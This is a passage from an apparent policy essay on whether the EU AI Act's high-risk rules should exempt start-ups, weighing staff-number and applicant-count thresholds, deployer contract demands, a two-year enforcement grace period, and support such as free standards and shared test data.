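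But start-ups and small companies make up 99% of companies in the EU, so exempting them all would remove most potential providers from the high-risk rules, including nearly every start-up that appliedAI classed as high-risk. Hacker and colleagues reject a general exemption because a small company's hiring system can discriminate as badly as a large one's. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A limit based on how many applicants a program assesses would track the possible harm more closely, although a company would lose its exemption as its product became more widely used.

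An exemption might not save the start-up much. The employers who buy its program have their own duties as deployers, and they need instructions and information from the provider to carry them out. Tiplu already receives tenders that require a product to meet all present and future legal requirements. Such a customer would probably use a contract to demand the same evidence from an exempt company.

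As a compromise, Kolain suggested keeping the duties but not strictly enforcing them against small companies for the first two years. This would give honest companies room for mistakes. But it would need an exception for serious violations, or it would have the same flaw Bering saw in a formal delay.

Support works better than exemption where the problem is the cost of proving that a product is safe. Free standards, a short documentation form and regular consultation hours with the authorities, which Hacker and colleagues recommend, reduce that cost. They do less for a company that cannot find 900 applicants from each group to test its ranking on. Shared test data and public money for testing would help such a company, but most of the relief in the amended Act concerns paperwork.
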